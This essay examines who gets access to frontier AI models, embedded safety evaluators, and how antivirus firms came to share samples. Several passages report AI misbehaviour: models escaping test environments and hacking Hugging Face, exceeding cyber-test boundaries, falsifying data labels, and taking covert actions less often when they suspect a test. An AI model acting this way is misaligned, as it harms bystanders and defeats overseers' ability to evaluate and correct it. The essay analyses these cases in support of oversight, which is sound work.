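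The department dropped its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale around the world the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By August OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. But the government still seems to have a say in who gets access. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that the lists of partners for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need the government's explicit approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. After the June shutdown, though, a company might well feel it has to comply with such requests.

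Companies wanted to be on the trusted-partner list but didn't understand how it worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Allied governments have had to wait too. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources, one of them a senior US official who called it standing policy for every new frontier model. The institute has still had some early access, since its December report on monitoring drew on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But a delay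 of a few weeks can take up most of the time before release, when developers can most easily act on an outside tester's findings. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in an AI-related crisis.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to play a larger role because it can see threats that developers can't. They favor negotiated agreements that secure access for federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. Developers had been extending access, but in June the government mostly took it away.

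### Is the selection fair?

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, both had access to Mythos Preview in April, while most of their smaller competitors did not. Whether that was unfair depends a good deal on what the two companies used it for.

Glasswing's stated purpose was to let partners find and fix flaws in their own systems. When CrowdStrike repairs its own software, its customers are safer, and a rival has little reason to complain. The objection that early access gives partners an unfair advantage is much stronger when a security firm builds the model into a product it sells. Anthropic announced in August that Mythos 5 would come to partners' defence tools, and OpenAI expanded a similar scheme the same month, as described in its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A start-up outside those schemes could lose customers to a competitor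 whose product uses a better model, however good the start-up's own engineers are.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own products for finding flaws in code, Claude Security and Codex Security, and several security firms do the same work. Each developer is therefore choosing among companies that may compete with its own product. This is a problem even if both developers act in good faith, because a firm they turn down can't tell whether they rejected it for weak security or for having a similar product.

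OpenAI tries to take judgement out of decisions about access. In its description of Daybreak, it argues that defensive capabilities shouldn't be concentrated in a few hands. It says it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises clear, objective criteria, with automated identity checks where possible. This approach works well for the lower tiers, where an identity check is the main hurdle, but less well at the top, where access is most valuable and someone at OpenAI still has to approve requests for the permissive models.

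Anthropic has defended its choices by arguing that a scarce and dangerous model should go first to those who maintain major browsers and operating systems, because a flaw in that code exposes an enormous number of people. This rule favours large companies because their software is so widely used. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools, and it has suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run the work in the medium term.

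These answers are reasonable for the first few months, but they get weaker as a programme grows, because a developer that admits thousands of users can no longer cite urgency as a reason for having no written rule. Ee and Kraprayoon offer two tests that such a rule could include. A defender might qualify because it protects many customers at once, as a cloud provider or managed security company does, or because an attack on it would do immediate and widespread harm, as with a power or water company. For the second group, they would also consider recovery time, since a well-protected part of the grid may be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

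Choosing defenders by reach favours companies like Cisco and Microsoft, while choosing them by the consequences of an attack favours a water utility with two IT staff. Glasswing started with the first kind and added some of the second in June. A published rule would have to specify how many places go to each kind, what security an applicant needs, how soon it gets a decision and whether it can appeal. It is reasonable to ask for such a rule, since Microsoft publishes entry conditions for its programme that warns security vendors about flaws early.

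Price can also limit access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want access programmes to include cheaper ones. A hospital may be unable to patch most of the vulnerabilities a scanner finds because its machines have to run all day. A cheap model that suggests other protections could help it more than access to Mythos.

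These problems don't get easier if the government decides which firms get access. A firm it leaves out has even less idea why, and can't turn to the other developer if both need the same approval.

### The vendor breach

Unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, which didn't require any failure in the partners' own security. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt list contractors, the developer's systems and each partner's systems among the weak points of any early-access programme, and they warn that a model reserved for a few defenders is an attractive target.

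Each new member gives outsiders another possible way to gain access. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one such breach in a year among 50 organisations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it would be about 87%. The 1% is invented, and good security would lower it, but a programme with thousands of members should assume that an outsider will gain access.

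The harm from a breach depends on what the intruder can reach. A stolen login to Mythos, unlike the leak of LLaMA's weights, leaves the model on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for odd behaviour and close the account. The intruder might still find a few serious flaws before the account is closed. Hardware keys, monitoring and limits on approved uses all shorten that time or reduce what a thief can do with it. They are a better response to the breach than keeping the list at 50, because the organisations left off would still face attackers with their own models a few months later.

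The breach does justify strict security requirements, but these again favour large firms, because a small utility may be unable to meet them. Such a utility could still benefit if a security company with access scanned its systems and sent back only the findings and fixes. This would limit the number of accounts and reach many more defenders, but it would also bring the chosen security companies more customers and make the developers' choice of companies more important.

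## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators want to know whether a model might work against the people who run it, rather than what it can do for a user, such as a water company with access to a cyber model. Many say they can't find this out from the model's outputs alone. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few of them work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems.

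### What outputs can't show

Stephen Casper and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024). An auditor who can only send prompts may miss failures that other prompts would trigger, and learns little about the cause of the failures they find. With access to the weights and gradients, an auditor can search for failures systematically, study what the model represents internally, and fine-tune it to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

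Models have since become better at recognising tests, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument on this. Apollo tests models for deception, usually shortly before their release. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, to measure how speculating about being tested affected its behavior. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about this raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's raw reasoning.

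Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

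If Astra suspected a test in half of the runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other half would be only 0.34%. For Astra to be as bad as Sol when it doesn't suspect a test, it would have to have suspected one in 1 − 0.0017/0.36, or about 99.5%, of the runs, and kept quiet about it in roughly half. An evaluator who can only read what Astra writes has no good way to rule that out. Testing for three days in six environments also leaves many situations untried.

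Anthropic has read its models' activations to look for signs that they suspect they are being tested but don't say so. In Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of this unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A newer method, which translates activations into sentences, showed such signs 16% of the time when the model had voiced nothing. Nobody has a record of the model's real suspicions to check these readings against, so the true rate could be higher or lower. This uncertainty is a good reason to let someone other than the developer repeat the measurements.

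Each kind of deeper access that Apollo asks for helps with a different check:

| Access | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model mentions a test, and whether a harmful act looks deliberate |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Whether safety training removed a dangerous tendency or only suppressed it |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the model can do more than it shows in a test |
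| Activations | Whether the model recognises a test, or represents a deceptive goal, without writing so |
| A version steered to treat the test as real | Whether good behaviour depends on suspecting a test |

Hurel and colleagues rated changing a model's internals, which fine-tuning does, as the riskiest kind of access. But an evaluator can do all five checks on the developer's computers without getting a copy of the weights.

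Apollo also proposes a rule of parity. If the developer's own testers used some kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. With this rule, nobody has to keep an official list of techniques up to date. But a developer that never builds a good testing method has nothing to share, so the rule needs a minimum standard alongside it, which Apollo also asks for.

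Apollo's business is evaluation, and it would benefit from deeper access. But the o3 figures come from a joint project with OpenAI and the Mythos figures come from Anthropic, so the case doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

### Problems that start before release

Even a perfect test of the finished model would come too late for some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and code, as AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) recounts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

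A developer's staff often use a model long before customers do. If it is misaligned, it might run somewhere in the company without permission or interfere with the training of its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator would want to know whether the monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off, and can't learn either from white-box access to the model.

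METR tried a version of this wider assessment in February and March 2026, looking at the risk from misaligned AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal model or models and see the raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, METR found nothing in the companies' redactions that was important to its conclusions. That statement is very useful because readers can't check the redacted information themselves.

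GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Charnock and Casper, goes further and recommends that developers start hosting evaluators now. The evaluators would cover the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. The paper calls for continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems.

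GovAI also argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls. Bringing evaluators into the office is therefore not necessarily riskier than giving them a login. Meta's LLaMA leaked after outside researchers had received the model itself. An evaluator working in the developer's office on the developer's laptop may see far more but have much less to lose or leak. The remaining risk is mostly that the evaluator will disclose what they remember.

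### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for slower AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic acted on it by mid-October, giving METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Ryan Greenblatt had similar access in 2024, but he was one researcher, while METR is an organisation that regularly publishes risk assessments of several companies.

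METR could have "employee-level" access without being free to publish what it finds, and Abdullahi notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence and transparency. An ordinary employee may read a great deal but publish none of it without the company's permission. If METR worked under the same rule, Anthropic would get a useful private review, and everyone else would have to trust that it went well. The right to publish, and to say what Anthropic removed, therefore matters about as much as the access. METR's spring report set a decent precedent for disclosing such removals.

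### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI published its expectations for outside assessors first. In September it set out four areas for them to work on and seven principles to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors may see some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, which could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each pilot at length.

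| Group | What it is to examine | What it is to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, viewed through the model's internals | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
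| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts |

Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and plans two public reports. One will cover what training rewarded, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again.

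Goodfire's pilot is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent opinion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. It describes six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's staff use devices and workspace that OpenAI provides. They can see at least one internal-only model, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security,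 confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This limit is useful but may be hard to apply in practice, since the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential too.

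The rule that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is that some of the danger arises before release, and this rule keeps the public from learning what they find about models at that stage. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives someone with authority a chance to act, but it doesn't help outside monitor builders or governments that aren't on the committee.

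If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and the committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. Transluce's description of the process doesn't mention an outside arbitrator or court.

So OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over what evaluators see and publish. In return, evaluators may describe that control. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential to the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These rights are the best part of the terms, because a company can't easily pass off a narrow assessment as a broad one if the assessor is free to say how narrow it was.

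### How far this is from "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Many AI safety researchers agree that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In OpenAI's defense, few employees of a large company can see everything either, so the pledge was always vague about which employee it referred to. A team that studies alignment tests has no obvious need for customer records or the design of next year's chips. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots clearly fall short of the pledge, but he also says people should be glad they exist, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access.

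An employee who notices something odd in a log can usually open the next log or ask whoever ran the job. An evaluator who has to file a request for each step will follow fewer leads, and will reveal each one to the company before knowing whether it matters. The pilots also end after weeks or months, while GovAI recommended continuous assessment.

OpenAI says the pilots carry out its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it. The omission is weak evidence of OpenAI's intent, but it does show a problem with a chief executive's public pledge: the company can later choose which of its promises a programme counts towards.

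### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both sides.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

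Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that OpenAI had given less access than it announced, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that even the pilot's original terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. This may be why Apollo called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

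The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's announcement split Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first. Chen spoke of "initial" access and Meinke of the "full" scope. Chen has a point if OpenAI meant to start with a slice of one training run and widen access later, but Meinke has one if OpenAI had told Apollo that the slice was the full scope. The announcement doesn't settle this, because in it OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" data without saying who would choose them.

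A narrow start is also not unusual among the pilots. METR's first phase covers a single training run, as the published plan specified. METR is looking for misbehaviour in that run, while Apollo wants to test broader claims about OpenAI's models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that a monitor would detect the reasoning behind it.

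Part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim for that model, but almost none on the third, because "never" is hard to verify. If a model attempted subversion once in a million internal sessions, an evaluator who read 10,000 random sessions would have about a 1% chance of finding a case. To do better, Apollo would need the monitoring records for all internal use and some way to check how much the monitors miss. If Meinke's description of the scope is right, Nightingale's verdict that it is "insufficient to assess the claims" more or less follows.

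The talks were still going on as of 5 December, so Apollo might yet get more. Its complaint may have been partly a bargaining move, as Chen implied. But Apollo could complain only because it had kept the right to describe the limits it faced. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public would have learned about the problem from a footnote in the final report, if at all.

### The dismissals

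Evaluators inside a company also depend on its staff to tell them which training run behaved strangely and which document is out of date. In October, OpenAI gave its employees a reason to be careful about such conversations.

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident independently. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The position paper on monitoring chains of thought lists them as its two lead authors. OpenAI dismissed both around the start of October, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. It said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

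In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to The Information, and denied any foul play in their communication with METR. They also feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope".

Their individual accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI had cited access to an executive's email, which Wang had been given for recruiting work and had asked IT staff to remove. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

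OpenAI replied that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust", beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face, but it hasn't disclosed the specific reasons. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, and all three researchers have an interest in how people see them. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true if he told METR things that he thought the audit needed but that the company thought he had no authority to share, though outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

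The prediction about METR was half right. The day after the letter, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it named METR as one of them. The fear of a more limited scope seems better founded after Apollo's complaint, though no public evidence connects the two events.

The pilots' rules about employees now matter more. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The restriction reasonably protects OpenAI from having one engineer's hunch reported as fact, but it doesn't protect the engineer. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor have good reason to say less than the assessor needs. OpenAI could fix much of this by listing in writing what staff may discuss with each assessor and promising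 not to punish anyone who stays within the list.

### Tests that went beyond their boundary

In August 2026, models went beyond the boundary of the test during cyber evaluations that third parties were running. The problem came from the models, whereas security objections to outside evaluation usually concern people who might steal or leak something. OpenAI tightened its rules for third-party cyber evaluations afterwards.

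Cyber evaluations are hard to run safely, whoever runs them. The evaluator wants to know the most the model can do, so the model needs tools, freedom to act and often fewer safeguards than customers get. If the test is poorly contained, it may harm people who have nothing to do with it. Evaluators who ask for a less restricted model should therefore have to show that they can contain it, which may be expensive for small research groups.

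The incidents are a reason to test the riskiest models on the developer's premises, where its security team can watch, but not to leave all testing to developers. The Hugging Face hack arose during OpenAI's own development work a month earlier. Both cases support having someone other than the operator check the test's boundary, and an embedded evaluator is well placed to do that.

### What tool builders get out of it

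Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees stays inside the company. A start-up that makes monitors gets no transcripts from Apollo's four months at OpenAI and no raw reasoning from Transluce's six weeks. It gets only the public reports, which come out months later with redactions. These could still be useful, because if METR finds that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, other monitor builders will want to test their own tools for the same gap. Makers of deepfake detectors get nothing from the four pilots, since none of them concerns media.

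Evaluators working inside the developers gain experience that rival tool makers can't buy. Transluce, which makes the transcript-searching tool Docent, can use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Even if neither group takes any files away, their staff will learn what real misbehaviour looks like in a frontier developer's logs and how well their own tools work on it.

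*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators check whether a developer's monitors cover all internal use, would detect a rogue deployment and can be trusted. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo, which has a conflict of interest because it sells Watcher. A harsh verdict on OpenAI's monitors might help Apollo sell Watcher to other companies, and a gentle one might help it sell Watcher to OpenAI. Meinke's public complaint is some evidence that Apollo isn't being gentle, but people shouldn't have to rely on public disputes to judge whether an assessor is independent.

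Goodfire is even closer to the company it is evaluating. It is using its own platform in the pilot, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

The groups and OpenAI have described some safeguards. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce publishes a policy on its independence and will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions it worked under. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods.

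Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure on an evaluator, but a subtler one remains. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets the deeper access planned for 2027, and a group whose reputation rests on working inside frontier companies would lose a lot if it weren't invited back. OpenAI's screening of staff for conflicts of interest creates a similar problem, because it lets the company help choose its own assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that many of its proposals build on independent auditing in other industries. Since 2002, after the Enron scandal, American law has barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. A similar rule would suit AI evaluation. It would stop an evaluator from selling monitoring tools to a developer while assessing it, and perhaps for a year afterwards.

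A complete ban on toolmaking would go too far. Very few people can assess a frontier company's monitors, and those who build monitors know best how they fail. Forcing people to choose between assessing monitors and building them would leave fewer good assessors and fewer good tools.

Embedded evaluators could also help outside builders by serving as the trusted third party that runs their monitors on the developer's own servers. An evaluator could run ten companies' monitors on the same traces and send each builder its scores, with descriptions of the cases its monitor missed. This would take some staff time and computing, which the developer or a public fund could pay for. The job should go to a group that has no monitor of its own to sell.

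## How antivirus companies came to share malware samples

Embedded evaluators see far more than the people who build monitors and detectors, and pass on very little of what they see. Antivirus companies had a similar problem in the 1980s, when each kept its own collection of malware (viruses, spyware and other hostile programs) and none was complete. They now send samples to direct competitors every day, under rules that took decades to work out.

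### Why one company's samples aren't enough

A traditional antivirus program checks each file against a list of signatures, patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Analysts need a copy of the malware to write its signature. SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* explains that new malware always has some time to spread before its signature is on the list. That time can be long if an antivirus company has to wait until the malware reaches one of its own customers.

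The WildList (1995) gives an idea of how little each company saw. Joe Wells, a virus specialist at IBM, compiled it from reports by 16 named people in ten countries, most of whom worked on antivirus products. The February 1995 edition lists 197 viruses that had infected real users. All 16 people reported Michelangelo, but 91 of the viruses appeared in only one person's reports. This count understates the gaps, because Wells left out any virus that a single participant had found at only one site.

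### A club of people who trusted each other

Antivirus companies used to advertise the size of their virus collections, and magazines compared how many viruses each product caught. *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) dates the shift to sharing samples to 1993. That year, the major companies issued a series of press releases, each claiming that competitors had missed some new virus, until it became clear that this was hurting the whole industry. At a European antivirus conference the same year, researchers from rival companies agreed to share samples.

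Individual researchers had already been swapping viruses. In December 1990, fewer than ten of them founded CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organisation, which had nearly 30 members by 1994. One of the founders, Skulason (1994), describes it in *CARO* as a club without fees or a charter, whose members met to drink beer and talk about viruses. One person would bring a portable server, and the others would connect their laptops, upload what they had and download the rest. Members joined as individuals and kept their place when they changed jobs. Skulason admits that marketing departments didn't always like their technical staff drinking with competitors.

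Under CARO's most important rule, members voted on each candidate for admission, and any member could veto. A candidate also failed if too many members abstained, which usually meant that few of them knew the person. Members turned away anyone who had written viruses or handed them out freely, and anyone who only wanted to collect them. They were strict because they exchanged live viruses, and a careless member could have done real damage.

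It was hard to replace this personal trust with an organisation. The Rapid Exchange of Virus Samples, an exchange for emergency samples, didn't let senders choose who received them. According to FitzGerald (2004), in *Show me the Virrii!*, it failed because influential researchers wouldn't accept this. Its successor looked much the same from outside, but senders could see who would get a sample and leave out anyone they didn't trust.

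The antivirus company ESET explained in WeLiveSecurity's *Giving samples to charity* (2008) that some exchanges were also backed by contracts and that reputable testing organisations could take part. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010) write that would-be testers outside the circle of trust had always had difficulty getting access to the shared collections.

Swapping whole collections worked less well as the amount of malware grew. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) reports that antivirus companies counted fewer than a million unique malicious programs in 2008 and more than a billion in 2014. Many of the files that companies sent each other were duplicates, and some weren't malware. In *samples.malware.org*, Ford, Walsh and Allen (2008) recall that collectors in 1995 cared mostly about the size of their collections. They give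 the example of CD 20, a two-byte program that does nothing except quit, which one company's scanner detected as malware.

### VirusTotal and the free riders

VirusTotal, a website that started in 2004 and now belongs to Google, gave antivirus companies a different way to share samples. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, and dozens of companies' scanners check it. The uploader sees the results from each scanner, and the companies get new malware to study. By 2016 the site was receiving about 400,000 files a day, mostly from the older antivirus companies, according to Arab News' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016).

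Subscribers could also look up the verdicts automatically. A start-up could take a file from a customer's computer, learn that forty scanners had flagged it as malicious, and present the result as its own. It paid VirusTotal a fee but gave nothing to the companies whose scanners produced the verdicts. Rivals suspected start-ups of doing this, including some worth over $1 billion. Newcomers often claimed in their advertising that antivirus was dead.

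On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal changed its terms to require scanning companies to put their own scanner on the public site before they could get other companies' verdicts through the API (*Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). New scanners would also need a certificate or an independent review that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry group.

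The rule covered companies' verdicts on malware but not the samples themselves, which the older companies were willing to keep sharing with newcomers. Stuart McClure, chief executive of the start-up Cylance, pointed out that his company could still download malware from VirusTotal and had lost only other companies' opinions of it (Menn, 2016, *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*).

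Cylance had given up access to the verdicts two weeks before the announcement because it didn't want to share its technology. SentinelOne lost access against its will, and said VirusTotal had no way to run a product that watches how programs behave. Palo Alto Networks said it had never relied on the verdicts. CrowdStrike negotiated and added its machine-learning scanner to the site in August 2016. Cylance added its own in July 2017 and agreed to a review by a testing lab (VirusTotal, 2017). Two of the four best-known targets were therefore contributing within 14 months of the announcement. The head of the testing firm AV-TEST had predicted that excluded companies would detect less malware, while Cylance said it hadn't suffered, but neither offered figures.

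The complaint about AMTSO was more serious because its members were almost all established antivirus companies and testers, so newcomers needed approval from a body their competitors dominated. SecurityWeek expected the two conditions to exclude most of the new companies. CrowdStrike and Cylance got in, which shows that well-funded start-ups could meet the conditions, though perhaps others could not.

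VirusTotal also limits how members may use the results. They may not copy another company's verdicts without checking them, use VirusTotal in place of an antivirus product, or rank products by their scores on the site. They need permission to use another company's name. Wells set a looser condition in 1995, when he let anyone quote the WildList as long as they credited it as a cooperative effort.

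In October 2025, VirusTotal added rewards alongside the penalty. Companies that contribute a scanner now get a discount based on how much they contribute and a free feed of "blindspots" (VirusTotal, 2025). The feed presumably contains malicious files that other scanners caught and theirs missed, which would be especially useful for improving their scanner.

### Ten thousand points a day

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit association of security companies, requires its members to contribute every day. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started it with a handshake agreement, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto's research group. Palo Alto and Symantec later took opposite sides in the VirusTotal dispute, so disagreeing about one kind of sharing didn't rule out cooperating on another.

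Members exchange malware files, the addresses of hostile servers and other traces of attacks, along with context such as the likely attacker or target. Michael Daniel, the Alliance's head, told Computerworld that each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An item that nobody had submitted before was worth 5 points, and each piece of context 10. A member could meet the minimum with 2,000 new items a day, or with about 286 if it attached three pieces of context to each. This scoring rewards companies for explaining what they send, which should reduce the junk that filled the old collections.

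A company can't pay to avoid the quota. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* says the Alliance allows neither free riders nor "pay-to-play", and that members share about 11 million items a month, with an average of three pieces of context each. If all of these items were new, they would earn enough points to meet the daily minimum for nearly 1,300 members, but the Alliance has only a few dozen. Either many of the items are repeats or most members share far more than they have to. In both cases, the quota probably isn't what keeps the exchange going.

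A quota also excludes people who have little to give. A university lab that wants to study attacks has no customers whose computers send it 286 new items a day. VirusTotal handles this better by giving academics and individual researchers a free tier with fewer features.

### What happened when phishing specialists didn't share

The best measurement of the harm done when defenders keep data to themselves comes from phishing, in which criminals set up a fake bank website and trick people into typing in their passwords. Banks hire take-down companies to find these sites and get them removed. In 2008, each company kept its own list of these sites, known as a feed, and treated it as a selling point.

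Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, analysed six months of feeds of phishing sites from several sources, including two take-down companies. Their software checked the sites repeatedly to see when each one disappeared. They could tell whether the company contracted to remove a site had known about it, and whether somebody else had known first. Moore, Clayton and Anderson give the results for one of the companies, which they call TA and which worked for 54 banks between October 2007 and March 2008.

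| Who knew about the site | Sites | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| Only TA | 4,118 | 17 hours |
| TA first, others later | 577 | 44 hours |
| Others first, TA later | 4,313 | 56 hours |
| Only others | 5,962 | 112 hours |

TA never learned about 40% of the known sites that impersonated its own clients, and those sites stayed up for more than four and a half days on average. When others found a site first, TA learned about it 50 hours later on average. The site was gone about six hours after that, so TA seems to have acted quickly once it knew.

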